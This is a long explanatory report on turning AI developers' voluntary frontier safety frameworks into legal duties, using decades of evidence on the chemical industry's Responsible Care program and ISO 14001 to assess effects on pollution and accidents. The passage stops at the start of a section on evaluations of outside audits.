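# Turning voluntary AI safety frameworks into legal duties: the evidence from Responsible Care and ISO 14001

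## Voluntary safety programs and what it means to write them into law

A voluntary safety program is a code or standard that firms can join or adopt without being legally required to. Industries have often written such programs under pressure from an accident or the threat of regulation. The programs commit firms to more than the law requires, such as lower emissions, safer plants and regular public reports. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models have made comparable promises in written policies for managing catastrophic risk. California, New York and the European Union now have laws that attach legal duties to such policies. Turning a voluntary practice into a legal duty in this way is called codification.

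In the 1990s, members of Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's program and the best-known of the older voluntary programs, cut their toxic emissions no faster than firms outside it. The program had never expelled a member for falling behind. Nobody can yet tell from direct observation whether an AI developer's own safety plan will achieve more once the law makes it binding. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the new requirements are too recent for a detailed judgment of how they will affect risk management or actual outcomes. Responsible Care and similar programs are a useful precedent because they have decades of records.

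### Two older programs and the AI frameworks

Responsible Care, the chemical industry's program, began in the United States in 1988, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Overview*. Members of the council, then named the Chemical Manufacturers Association, ratified it in October 1989. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes ten guiding principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices, which every firm in the association had to adopt. The codes prescribed activities without specifying results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but named no amount, so a company could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices. Each firm assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the findings. A board member of the association called the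 approach "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The council has since made outside audits compulsory, and companies now practice Responsible Care in nearly 70 economies.

ISO 14001 is a standard for environmental management that firms in any industry can use. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a Geneva body that develops voluntary standards, first issued it in 1996. *EMS Under ISO 14001*, from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), describes a repeating cycle in which an organization adopts an environmental policy, decides which of its effects on the environment are significant, sets targets, carries out a plan and checks the results. The organization chooses its own targets and its own criteria for significance, which may include cost. The EPA's *Frequent Questions About Environmental Management Systems* notes that the 2015 edition does not prescribe standards of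 performance. ISO revised the text in 2026 to put more weight on measurable results, without changing its purpose. Unlike early Responsible Care, ISO 14001 has third-party certification, in which an outside auditor confirms that a firm's management system meets the standard. Certification is optional, and ISO does not perform it. Quality Digest, a trade magazine, puts the number of certified organizations at more than 670,000.

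A frontier safety framework is a developer's own written policy for finding and limiting catastrophic risks from its most capable AI models. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. There is no common text or association to join, and each developer can rewrite its policy alone. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates the accountability of these commitments as failing, partly because a laboratory that weakens its standards gives its competitors a market incentive to do the same. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow such a policy, which the law calls a frontier AI framework. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the policy must cover how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities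 and what precautions it will take when a model passes a set threshold. The legislators openly presented the law as codifying existing practice. They wrote, in a passage reproduced in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of safety rules and cases, that the major developers had already established these frameworks "as an industry best practice", but that not all developers reported consistently or sufficiently.

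### A shared reputation

Firms promise more than the law demands partly because outsiders cannot easily tell one firm from another. In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Over the 1980s, the share of Americans with a favorable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and industry polls showed that people who lived more than a few miles from a plant did not distinguish between companies. Governments can also treat an industry as a single group. When US officials could not establish which firms had filled the country's toxic waste dumps, they charged all chemical producers a fee for the cleanup.

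Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), describe this situation as a reputation commons. Firms share their industry's good name, and any of them can spoil it, just as any user can spoil a shared fishery. To measure the effect, Barnett and King tracked the share prices of other firms with chemical operations for five days after each of 92 accidents at chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000. Before Bhopal, an average accident reduced the value of other firms in the same line of business by about 0.3%. The loss was about 1.1% between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, and negligible afterwards. The timing doesn't prove that the program caused the recovery, although Barnett and King checked whether public concern had simply faded and did not find that it had. They also found that members gained no more protection from other firms' accidents than non-members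 did.

That last finding means that firms could free ride, enjoying a common benefit while others paid for it. A chemical firm outside the association paid nothing for the codes, plant tours or advertising, yet its shares recovered too. Some firms still have reason to pay. A company as large as DuPont has so much to lose from the industry's bad name that repairing it may be worth the cost even if others contribute nothing. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation*, an analysis of ten years of data from the chemical industry, supports this account because firms appeared to take part to sustain a generally useful institution rather than to gain a benefit reserved for members.

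Other firms may join for worse reasons. Membership offers a kind of insurance, since after an accident a firm can point to the code and argue that it followed accepted practice and was not negligent. This is most valuable to the firms most likely to need it. The result is adverse selection, in which the program attracts worse performers than the firms that stay out, because membership hides the difference. King and Lenox compare the effect to a smoke screen. An observer could learn something from the different ways firms would respond to public pressure on their own, but learns less when they all display the same label.

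Moral hazard can affect even a firm that joined in good faith. Members put in less effort than they promised because nobody can observe or punish the shortfall, and because the insurance weakens their reason to try. A firm may end up with symbolic adoption, taking on the program's documents and label without changing its conduct. This can happen without deceit, since managers can sincerely believe that a new manual and committee make a plant safer.

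*The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) sorts firms by whether they join a program and whether they improve. Leaders join and improve, laggards join but don't improve, loners improve without joining, and free riders do neither. Laggards harm the program's credibility most, because they make the label less informative for everyone who has earned it.

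### Can a program work without penalties?

Many economists conclude from this that self-regulation needs sanctions, which are penalties for breaking the program's rules, such as expulsion, public exposure or a fine. On this theory, without sanctions, bad firms join, good firms make less effort and the program as a whole weakens.

According to a rival theory, mainly from sociologists and researchers who study institutions, a program can change behavior without formal penalties in three ways. The first and most direct is shaming. An executive whose firm comes last in a comparison, even a private one, is embarrassed in front of people whose opinion matters, and the chemical association regarded this as its most effective form of pressure. The second is shared norms, which work more slowly. A code that makes manufacturers responsible for their products after they leave the factory may in time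 change what managers regard as their job. Third, firms can exchange good practice. The association ran numerous workshops on environmental management, where less advanced plants could learn what more advanced ones had tried. All three should affect the worst performers most, because they have the most to be ashamed of and the most to learn.

The theory is supported by real cases documented by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, in which communities managed their own fisheries, forests and aquifers. The users could negotiate common rules, observe one another and enforce what they had agreed. King and Lenox doubt that the lesson carries over to an industry's reputation. Overfishing depletes the stock that fishermen depend on, whereas pollution hurts the chemical firms responsible only if the public notices. Their association can therefore protect them by influencing public opinion without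 reducing pollution. Exchange of practice is also limited, because a firm has little reason to copy another firm's improvement if it costs more than it saves.

Much therefore depends on whether anyone can see what a member does, and whether doing better is also profitable. The theories make opposite, testable predictions: members should improve faster than non-members if informal pressure is enough, and more slowly if opportunism prevails. King and Lenox interpret their results as support for letting "informed outsiders", such as a regulator or an independent certifier, impose sanctions. King still argues, in the Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, that voluntary programs will have to be part of the answer to world problems, because firms can regulate where nations cannot.

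### Selection effects and treatment effects

Comparing members with outsiders is difficult because firms choose whether to join a program, and whatever led them to join may also explain how much they pollute. The pollution data themselves are good. Since 1987, the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), a US public record, has listed the toxic releases that plants above set thresholds must report each year.

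To illustrate the problem, suppose an industry has ten plants of equal size. Five emit 100 tons of a solvent a year and join a program; the other five emit 60 tons and stay out. The program lowers each member's emissions by 10 tons. In the same year, a rise in the solvent's price lowers emissions by 5 tons at every plant, member or not.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each member | 100 tons | 85 tons | −15 tons |
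| Each outsider | 60 tons | 55 tons | −5 tons |

The program helped every plant that joined, reducing members' emissions by 10 tons. Subtracting the outsiders' change from the members' change gives this figure, provided that the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel. A journalist who looks only at the "after" column could call the program a sham because members emit 30 tons more than outsiders. That gap combines a selection effect of plus 40 tons, the difference that existed before anyone joined, with a treatment effect of minus 10 tons, the change the program caused. The association's press office could overstate the effect by claiming the members' whole 15-ton reduction, 5 tons of which came from the price rise.

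Fixed effects extend this subtraction to many plants and many years. The statistician gives every plant its own constant, which absorbs whatever about the plant stays the same, such as its location or its product, and gives every year a constant for events that affect all plants alike:

emissions of plant *i* in year *t* = *aᵢ* + *bₜ* + *d* × (1 if a member that year, otherwise 0) + error

In the example, *a* is 100 for members and 60 for outsiders, *b* falls by 5 in the later year, and *d*, the treatment effect, is minus 10. This method can estimate *d* only from plants that change their membership status. Of about 1,500 chemical firms in King and Lenox's data, 130 belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996, so the estimate had to come from the firms that entered or left in between. A plant's constant also doesn't account for things that change over time. If a plant joins in the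 year it hires a better manager, the estimate of the program's effect will include the manager's effect.

Matching pairs each member with an outsider of similar size, product and past emissions, and compares the two afterwards. Researchers can match plants only on what has been recorded, so they can't match on the quality of managers if no database contains it. Sometimes a member has no similar outsider. In the table, every member starts at 100 tons and every outsider at 60, so a researcher who matched on past emissions would have no pairs to compare.

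The instrumental variables method is less direct. It uses a factor, called the instrument, that leads some plants to join and has no other connection with their pollution. Suppose the program's advisers have an office in one city, and 60% of nearby plants join but only 20% of distant ones. If the two groups are otherwise alike and the nearby plants emit 4 tons less on average, the extra 40 percentage points of membership must account for those 4 tons. Dividing 4 by 0.4 gives an average reduction of 10 tons for each plant that joined because the office was near. The estimate is wrong if the instrument affects pollution in some other way, for example if the advisers also help plants that never join. No statistical test can fully rule this out, so readers have to judge how likely it is.

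Barnett and King also used a selection correction. They first estimated how likely each firm was to join, given traits such as its size and its focus on chemicals, and then adjusted the main comparison for that likelihood. None of these methods corrects bad data, and King and Lenox acknowledge that members of Responsible Care may have reported their emissions more carefully than outsiders, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

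### Three duties a law can create

Codification would remove much of the free riding and adverse selection, because firms covered by the law could no longer choose whether to join. But Lenox expects that if the state compels firms to follow an industry's standards, the result will resemble ordinary regulation and probably lose most of the efficiency that made self-regulation attractive. Something close to this happened in the chemical industry as public law caught up with its code. Quality Digest reported that the share of Responsible Care that went beyond regulatory requirements fell from 87% in 1988 to 25% by 2002.

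A legislature can try to keep the flexibility of voluntary programs by using management-based regulation, which requires firms to plan and manage their own risks but does not set a limit or prescribe a technology. Such a law can impose any of three duties, which differ greatly in strength.

If the law requires a written plan, every firm in scope must produce one, and if it also requires publication, outsiders can compare the plans. But a developer could comply with a three-page document that only states good intentions, which would still be symbolic adoption.

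A duty to follow the plan penalizes developers for breaking their promises, which addresses moral hazard as long as somebody can detect the breach. SB 53 requires developers both to write a plan and to follow it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that the law provides for fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, but that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. The duty also gives developers and their lawyers a reason to prefer fewer and vaguer promises, because a promise to "consider appropriate measures" is much harder to break than a promise to stop training at a precise threshold.

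Only a duty to write a good enough plan deals with that incentive, because it lets someone other than the developer reject a weak plan. The European Union has moved in this direction. Developers that sign the code of practice under its AI Act must give the EU's AI Office frameworks that meet specified criteria for risk management. The difficulty is that the regulator must know enough about the risks to define "good enough", and the firms usually know more.

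## Responsible Care and pollution, 1989 to 2001

Responsible Care began in Canada in the mid-1980s, and the American chemical industry association adopted it after the Bhopal disaster. According to Lenox, the association hoped, among other things, to avoid costly government intervention by showing legislators that chemical firms could police themselves. The program let each member decide what counted as good enough.

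### The program before compulsory audits

The six codes covered emergency response and relations with neighbors, pollution prevention, the prevention of fires and explosions, transport, employees' health and safety, and the handling of products after sale. The Chemical Manufacturers' Association's *Responsible Care*, which sets out the codes in full, lists 14 practices for preventing pollution. Each plant had to keep an inventory of its wastes and releases, update it at least once a year, set priorities for reducing them and discuss its progress with employees and the public. Companies were to "strive for annual reductions", but the code allowed for increases when production rose. Companies assessed themselves each year only on how far they had implemented each practice, so a company could report full implementation in a year when its emissions rose.

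In *Policing Pollution* (1994), a report to Australia's Criminology Research Council, Gunningham wrote that companies were in effect grading their own exam papers. The industry's slogan was "Don't trust us, track us", but outsiders had little information with which to track companies. A vice-president of the American association acknowledged that no one could use the annual reports to compare companies. In 1992, Union Carbide's chief executive complained that companies' voluntary progress reports used different formats, time frames and definitions.

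The association tightened its oversight slowly, as Nash describes in *Industry Codes of Practice*. At first it set no deadline for adopting the practices, and only a consultant who compiled the totals knew how any individual firm was doing. From 1994, a firm could volunteer for an outside review of its management systems. Reviewers checked, for example, that the firm had a documented plan for transport accidents, but not whether the plan would work. The firm decided who could see their report. About half the members had completed a review by July 2000. In 1996, the board gave members until the end of 1999 to put every practice in place, and began disclosing the names of lagging firms to one of its committees. Some firms reportedly resigned under the pressure, although the association maintained that it had expelled nobody. Outside certification became mandatory for all participants only in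 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*.

A trade association depends on its members' dues, so it has good reason not to expel them, and antitrust law often limits the penalties that competitors can impose on one another. Expulsion was still possible. The National Association of Chemical Distributors, whose members store and deliver chemicals, started a similar code in 1991. It ended three memberships in 1995 and later ended nine more when firms refused an on-site audit. Nash explains that the distributors had a commercial reason to accept audits. The manufacturers that supplied them were already sending inspectors, and one audit was less trouble than many.

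### Turning releases into a pollution score

King and Lenox studied whether members of Responsible Care polluted less. They needed a measure of pollution that adjusted for a plant's size and for how hard its product was to make cleanly. They started with the Toxics Release Inventory for 1987 to 1996, which doesn't record plant size, and matched it with employee numbers from Dun & Bradstreet, a business information company. They could match 3,606 of 4,221 chemical plants, about a third of which belonged to members.

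Adding up pounds of different chemicals would treat food coloring like phosgene, a chemical weapon. King and Lenox therefore weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity, using the EPA's thresholds for reporting accidental spills. The threshold is one pound for a highly toxic chemical such as arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, a relatively harmless solvent. A chemical's weight is one divided by its threshold. Suppose that in one year a plant releases 20,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, 300 pounds of a chemical with a 100-pound threshold and 10 pounds of arsenic. Its weighted total is:

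20,000 ÷ 5,000 + 300 ÷ 100 + 10 ÷ 1 = 4 + 3 + 10 = 17

If the plant stopped releasing the arsenic, the physical weight of its releases would fall by 0.05% and its weighted total would fall by 59%.

King and Lenox then calculated each plant's relative emissions, the gap between what it released and what would be expected for its size and line of business. For each line of business in each year, they fitted a curve relating weighted emissions to the number of employees. If the curve predicts 12 for the plant in the example, its actual total of 17 is 5 above the prediction. They divided each gap by the usual spread, so that plants in different lines of business could be compared. With a spread of 10, this plant would score +0.5, and a plant cleaner than predicted would score below zero. A firm's score is the average for its plants, with larger plants counting for more. The score doesn't show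 whether a firm has chosen a dirty business, such as making cellulose fibers, so they measured that separately.

### Which firms belonged

King and Lenox used a probit model to estimate how each trait affected a firm's probability of being a member, holding the other traits constant. In 1990, larger firms, firms that concentrated on chemicals, and well-known firms were more likely to be members. The researchers identified well-known firms by asking business students whether they recognized each company's name or brands. These results fit the theory that firms with the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation will pay to repair it. Firms that polluted more than their size and line of business predicted were also more likely to be members, as were firms in dirtier lines of business.

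The last two results look like adverse selection, but King and Lenox's evidence that the program attracted dirty firms is much weaker than their evidence that members were dirtier than comparable outsiders. Most members in 1990 had not chosen Responsible Care. They already belonged to the trade association when it made the program a condition of membership. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, a later study of the same industry, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger report that 89% of their observations of participating plants came from firms that had belonged to the association in 1988 and 1989. Those firms can't have joined to hide behind a program that did not yet exist. Dirty firms might still have stayed for that reason, but King and Lenox found no rush of dirty firms into the program, or of clean firms out of it, after 1990.

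### Whether members improved faster

To test the program's effect, King and Lenox measured how much each firm's relative emissions fell from one year to the next. In the raw data, members and non-members improved at almost exactly the same rate. But members had started dirtier, and dirty firms usually improve faster, because some have had an accidental release that doesn't recur the next year and others have yet to make the cheapest reductions. Once the model controlled for a firm's starting point, size and other traits, members were improving more slowly than comparable non-members.

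The table shows the estimated difference between members' and non-members' yearly improvement from 1990 to 1996, in units of the relative emissions score. A negative figure means members improved more slowly. The 95% ranges are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Model | Estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | −0.045 | −0.072 to −0.018 |
| Firms, with fixed effects | −0.070 | −0.148 to +0.008 |
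| Plants | −0.021 | −0.037 to −0.005 |
| Plants, with fixed effects | −0.009 | −0.050 to +0.032 |

The differences are small compared with the standard deviation of firms' yearly changes, which was about 0.4. With fixed effects, neither estimate is statistically significant. The plant estimate shrank by more than half, while the firm estimate grew but its margin of error almost tripled because so few firms entered or left the program during those years. The fixed-effects models give no good evidence that membership slowed improvement, and no sign that it helped. All four models explained only 5% to 7% of the variation in improvement. Pollution often stays level for years and then drops when a plant installs new equipment, which makes any one year's change hard to predict.

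King and Lenox also compared the years before and after the program began, counting firms that belonged to the association before 1990 as members throughout. This comparison can include every member because the program started for all of them at once. They measured the yearly percentage fall in a firm's or plant's total weighted emissions. The next table shows how much that rate of improvement rose after 1989, in percentage points a year.

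| Model | Non-members | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | +10.8 | +1.7 |
| Firms, with fixed effects | +11.9 | +1.1 |
| Plants | +13.1 | +5.7 |
| Plants, with fixed effects | +19.3 | +10.7 |

Non-members' improvement sped up more than members' in every row, and the gap remains statistically significant with fixed effects. This is the strongest evidence in the paper that members fell behind. King and Lenox conclude that members improved no faster than they had before the program. Their firm-level figures support this, but in the plant-level figures members appear to have sped up, though less than non-members.

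The comparison also relies on a short baseline, the first three years of a new reporting system, when some firms may still have been learning to measure their releases. In 1990, Congress strengthened the Clean Air Act, which may have affected members and non-members differently. King and Lenox also suggest that Responsible Care may have improved non-members' performance more than members' by drawing critics' attention to non-members. If so, the program could have reduced pollution across the industry while making its own members look bad by comparison.

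Total weighted emissions in the industry fell by nearly half between 1987 and 1996. According to Gunningham, the association claimed that its members had cut emissions by more than 29% in the five years to 1993, a figure based entirely on members' own reports. Even if the figure was accurate, it could not show what the program had achieved, because firms outside the association were also cutting their emissions.

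Later accounts differ in how strongly they state the result. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported that members had improved "significantly slower than the chemical industry as a whole". Nash wrote only that they had improved no faster. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) cite the paper as evidence that voluntary programs can be counterproductive. King and Lenox described the hypothesis that members improved more slowly as "weakly supported". Nash's wording is closest to what their models support.

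### A longer record and a different method

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger objected that the earlier study's fixed-effects models were too imprecise and that its other models did not account for firms' reasons for joining. They extended the data to 2001 and used instrumental variables to account for those reasons.

One set of instruments came from a firm's other plants. A firm joins Responsible Care as a whole, but pollution depends on what happens at each plant. If Dow Chemical came under local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey, for example, the program would become cheaper or more useful to the company. If Dow then joined, its plant in Louisiana would become a participant although nothing had changed there. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger therefore predicted membership from traits of a firm's other plants, such as their neighborhoods, their lines of business and how much of their pollution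 fell under strict federal rules for hazardous air pollutants.

About a quarter of the plants in the economists' sample belonged to firms with no other plant. To include these plants, they used two further instruments: whether the firm had belonged to the association before Responsible Care existed, and how common membership was in the firm's line of business. In an early draft, they also used the firm's membership in the previous year.

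The first set of instruments is valid only if a company's cleanup of its plants in New Jersey doesn't make it cheaper to clean up its plants in Louisiana. This assumption is demanding because engineers within a company can share what they learn, and shared learning was one of the main ways Responsible Care was supposed to work. The other instruments have a similar weakness, because firms that belonged to the association in 1988 were larger and dirtier than outsiders, and their pollution might have followed a different course even without the program. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tested for disagreement between instruments and found none, but such a test can miss a flaw that all the instruments share.

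The draft covers 2,735 plants. In an ordinary regression, plants in the program had over 20% more toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee than other plants, after controlling for size, location, line of business and the previous year's pollution. With instrumental variables, the difference fell to about 5% (95% interval from 2% lower to 12% higher) and was not statistically significant. On these figures, most of the apparent harm was a selection effect, as firms that found it hard to reduce pollution were more likely to be members.

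The final version, published in 2013, covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms and reaches a harsher conclusion. It estimates that toxicity-weighted pollution was 15.9% higher at members' plants than at comparable plants outside the program, and that pollution intensity was 15.1% higher. Plants in the sample were reducing their pollution by about 4% a year on average, so an increase of that size would cancel nearly four years of reductions.

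The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the draft's 5% is the effect of a single year. The draft's model starts from each plant's pollution the year before, about 90% of which carries over on the model's proportional scale. A 5% effect each year would therefore add up to 9.5% after two years and almost 14% after three. The interval also widens, and after three years it runs from roughly 5% lower to more than 30% higher. Another version of the model, which replaced the previous year's pollution with a constant for each plant, gave an estimate of 11%, which was still not significant.

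The draft's results are thus compatible with a 15.9% increase in pollution, but also with no effect. The estimate depends on which plants the sample includes, how the researchers define pollution and how they model its persistence from year to year, so 15.9% should not be treated as a precise measurement of harm. Both versions give better grounds for ruling out the large, rapid reduction that the program's supporters needed to show.

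### Why members did no better

King and Lenox attribute the program's failure mainly to its lack of sanctions. They can't test this directly with their data, because every member faced the same weak rules. They rely instead on the example of the nuclear power industry's institute, which could report a poor performer to a regulator with the power to shut down its plant.

The association's later efforts to tighten its oversight offer a partial test of whether the program needed closer supervision. If it did, members should have done better after the voluntary reviews of 1994 and the naming of laggards in 1996. In their draft, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated the effect separately for four periods. Members' pollution intensity was 9% higher than that of comparable plants in 1990 to 1992, 5% higher in 1993 to 1995, 2% higher in 1996 to 1998 and 9% higher again in 1999 to 2001. These estimates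 show no lasting improvement, although the margins of error, 8 to 10 points either way, could hide a modest one. The results don't refute the case for sanctions, since an optional review with a private report barely counts as one.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger suggest that some firms used the program as a substitute for reducing pollution. Their draft provides some support for this, since the program's estimated effect was worst at plants that had been relatively clean. At the dirtiest plants, participation may have led to some reduction, as the theory of shaming and shared practice would predict, but the estimated reduction was statistically significant for only about 1% of the observations of participating plants. The economists also suggest that regulators may have relaxed their scrutiny of members, but they did not design the study to find out why the program failed.

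Managers may also have put their effort into other parts of the program. Howard, Nash and Ehrenfeld (1999), in *Industry codes as agents of change*, studied how 16 companies put the codes into practice. According to Nash's later summary, Responsible Care led some companies to do little more than write down what they already did, while at others senior managers took charge and spent heavily. But all 16 had begun to audit the safety of the carriers that transported their chemicals, and many interviewees thought the whole purpose of the program was dealing with the local community. Only one of the six codes was about routine emissions. After Bhopal, managers may have cared more about preventing accidents, which later researchers studied separately.

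### Objections to the measurements

*Improving Environmental Performance Assessment* (Toffel and Marshall, 2004) compared the growing number of methods for weighting chemicals by toxicity. King and Lenox used spill thresholds, and their findings did not change when they repeated the analysis with a set of weights from Purdue University. The choice could have mattered a great deal, because the spill thresholds had a correlation of only 0.13 with the Purdue weights and 0.43 with a newer set of EPA weights.

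A more serious problem is that neither team knew how much each plant produced. Without production figures, a plant that doubles both its output and its emissions wrongly appears to have become less careful. King and Lenox estimated plants' sizes in earlier years partly from a production ratio that companies report to the Toxics Release Inventory. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger consider this ratio almost useless, because a plant whose output fell by 20% might enter 0.8, 8 or 80. Such errors tend to hide real effects, good or bad. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used yearly employee numbers instead, which would mislead if members' output grew faster than their workforces. To check, they tried other measures, including total pollution unadjusted for employees, and none showed a reduction.

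Responsible Care may have led members to report their emissions more carefully than non-members, because its pollution code required an inventory at every plant. Fixed effects and instruments cannot correct for a change in reporting that the program caused, and neither study can rule this out. However, more careful reporting would probably explain a one-time jump in reported emissions more easily than a gap between members and non-members that was as wide in 1999 to 2001 as in 1990 to 1992.

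Another objection is that results for a typical plant may not reflect the industry's total pollution. A footnote in Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's draft reports that members' average toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year between 1990 and 2000, against 2.6% for non-members. This seems to contradict the rest of the paper, but a few extremely dirty plants dominate such an average. The regressions use proportional changes, so a 10% cut counts the same at a small, clean plant as at the country's worst polluter. If the worst polluters among the members made deep cuts, people nearby may have benefited a great deal even though the typical member did no better than its competitors. Neither study establishes how much of those cuts, if any, Responsible Care caused.

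## Responsible Care: accidents, outside audits and lighter inspection

Members of Responsible Care did not cut their pollution faster than other chemical firms, but the program may have made their plants safer. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, the two economists who had followed members' pollution up to 2001, also examined accident records for the same period. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, they estimated that membership prevented 2.99 serious accidents a year per 100 participating plants, a reduction of about 69%. When they used matching instead, the estimate fell to 0.66. The larger estimate is more than four times the smaller, and the statistical evidence for it is weak.

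### How the accident study worked

The accident records came from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety in the United States. Employers had to report any work-related accident that killed someone or sent at least three people to the hospital. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran linked these reports to the Toxics Release Inventory and to lists of the program's members. Their data covered 2,963 chemical plants owned by 1,867 firms from 1988 to 2001 and included 304 serious accidents, 110 of them fatal. They looked separately at 212 accidents that the program was most likely to prevent. These either involved a leak, high pressure, a fire or an explosion, or led investigators to cite a safety violation that the program's codes also covered.

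In the raw data, members had 1.59 serious accidents a year for every 100 plants, and non-members had 1.12. Members tended to be larger, and plants with more workers have more people who can be hurt. The economists therefore controlled for plant and firm size, line of business, union status, neighborhood, and past OSHA inspections and fines. They used pollution intensity as a rough measure of how hazardous a plant was.

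The study used a bivariate probit model to allow for differences that its data did not record. The model estimates two equations together, one for whether a plant's owner belongs to the program and one for whether the plant has a serious accident in a given year. The estimated correlation between the unrecorded causes of membership and of accidents was 0.29, which suggests that firms with a hidden tendency to have accidents were more likely to be members. The model therefore assumes that, without the program, members would have had many more accidents than their recorded traits alone would predict.

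The instrument was the share of a firm's toxic releases that were hazardous air pollutants, which federal rules required plants to control with expensive equipment. A firm that already had to buy the equipment could follow the program's pollution code at little extra cost and gain publicity by joining. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argued that this share should affect accidents only through its effect on whether firms joined. Burning off vapors before they leave a plant does not prevent falls or burst tanks. The EPA and OSHA enforced their rules separately, and diseases caused by long exposure to toxic chemicals appear too late to count as accidents.

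This instrument is open to doubt. Firms that release a lot of hazardous pollutants may also run more dangerous processes, and controls for line of business and pollution intensity can only partly account for that. In *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, another team of economists used the same federal rules to predict the opposite. They expected firms that had already paid for compulsory equipment to be less willing to spend money on a voluntary program. In their data from 1995 to 2010, the share of hazardous pollutants had no statistically significant effect on membership.

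### How much safer members became

The table shows the model's estimates for members' plants, in accidents per 100 plants a year.

| Type of accident | Without the program | With the program | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All serious accidents | 4.31 | 1.32 | −2.99 |
| Accidents the program was most likely to prevent | 6.70 | 0.95 | −5.75 |
| Fatal accidents | 1.10 | 0.50 | −0.60 |

The reductions in the first two rows are significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than the usual 5%. The reduction in fatal accidents is not significant. By the model's estimate, the program would prevent 1.8 accidents per 100 plants a year, averaged over all the plants in the sample, including those of non-members. The 95% interval runs from about 4.0 fewer accidents to 0.4 more.

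The first two rows also contradict each other. Every accident in the second row also counts as a serious accident in the first, yet without the program the model predicts 6.70 accidents of the narrower type and only 4.31 serious accidents in total. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated the rows separately, and a few hundred accidents were too few to predict precisely what would have happened without the program.

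Even 4.31 is hard to believe, because it implies that without the program members would have had nearly four times as many accidents per plant as non-members actually had. Matching plants by their estimated likelihood of belonging to the program gives a smaller estimate of 0.66. This implies that the program reduced members' accidents by around 30%, from about 2.25 per 100 plants to the 1.59 they actually had.

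The two methods differ mainly because matching does not adjust for hidden differences between members and non-members. Matching understates the program's benefit if members ran more dangerous processes than the data show, and overstates it if they had better managers to begin with. The bivariate probit is meant to correct for both possibilities, but it depends on the doubtful instrument and on an assumption that the hidden factors follow a bell curve. A reduction of 30% is more plausible than one of 69%, though neither estimate is secure.

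Finger and Gamper-Rabindran valued the avoided accidents at $180 million to $800 million a year, with the lower figure based on matching. They assumed that each accident caused $26 million in property damage and that 1,037 plants benefited. That is how many plants took part at any time during the study, but only about 600 took part in a typical year. Using 600 would reduce both estimates by around 40%.

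### Why safety could improve when pollution did not

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the difference between the accident and pollution results to how much a firm gained from each kind of improvement. Preventing an accident saves the firm money on repairs, insurance and legal claims. Several chemicals in the Toxics Release Inventory were unregulated, so a firm that released less of them often gained nothing.

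Shareholders had a direct interest in preventing accidents too. Barnett and King found that a chemical firm's own shares lost about 1.4% of their expected value in the five days after an accident that injured three or four employees. If an employee died, the shares lost a further 2.6%.

Safety improvements also tended to cost less than emissions cuts. A company can often make a plant safer by changing how people work and what managers pay attention to, whereas reducing emissions usually requires new equipment or a redesigned process. Workers also have their own reasons to follow a safety procedure that protects them.

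Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that, even if preventing accidents was very profitable, firms needed a program to make them do it because senior managers had neglected safety until the program drew their attention to it. Chief executives had to sign their firms' annual reports. At quarterly regional meetings, chief executives of leading firms pressed those whose firms had fallen behind. Plants also had to audit their own safety, which could reveal problems that managers had missed.

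This explanation fits the results, but the economists did not test it. All members faced the same requirements, so they could not compare firms whose executives signed reports with firms whose executives didn't. Government regulation could also account for some of the improvement. In 1992, OSHA introduced a rule for preventing major chemical accidents, which may have improved members' records more than non-members' if members had more plants that handled dangerous chemicals. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran conclude that governments should use self-regulation to complement their own rules, because those rules help determine which improvements are worth a firm's money.

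### Outside audits become compulsory

Responsible Care still had a credibility problem. Companies were supposed to make their environmental and safety policies public. In 1992 a campaign group, the Public Interest Research Group, phoned 192 participating plants to ask nine questions about those policies. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those answered every question. When the group repeated the survey in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to share the required information. By 2002, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, government rules had caught up with the codes, outsiders were withdrawing their support and companies had begun to distance themselves from the program.

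That year the association decided to require third-party certification. From 2005, every member had to hire an independent auditor to check its management system at its headquarters and at a sample of its plants. Members had until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits and had to renew their certificates every three years.

Members could choose an audit of Responsible Care's management system alone or a combined audit, called RC14001, that also covered ISO 14001. Quality Digest reported that members had asked for the combined audit because their customers were demanding ISO 14001, and that a company that passed it received a certificate for each program.

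The new rule let economists measure the effect of outside audits separately from the effect of membership, by subtracting the change in non-members' performance after 2005 from the change in members' performance.

### Two evaluations of the audits

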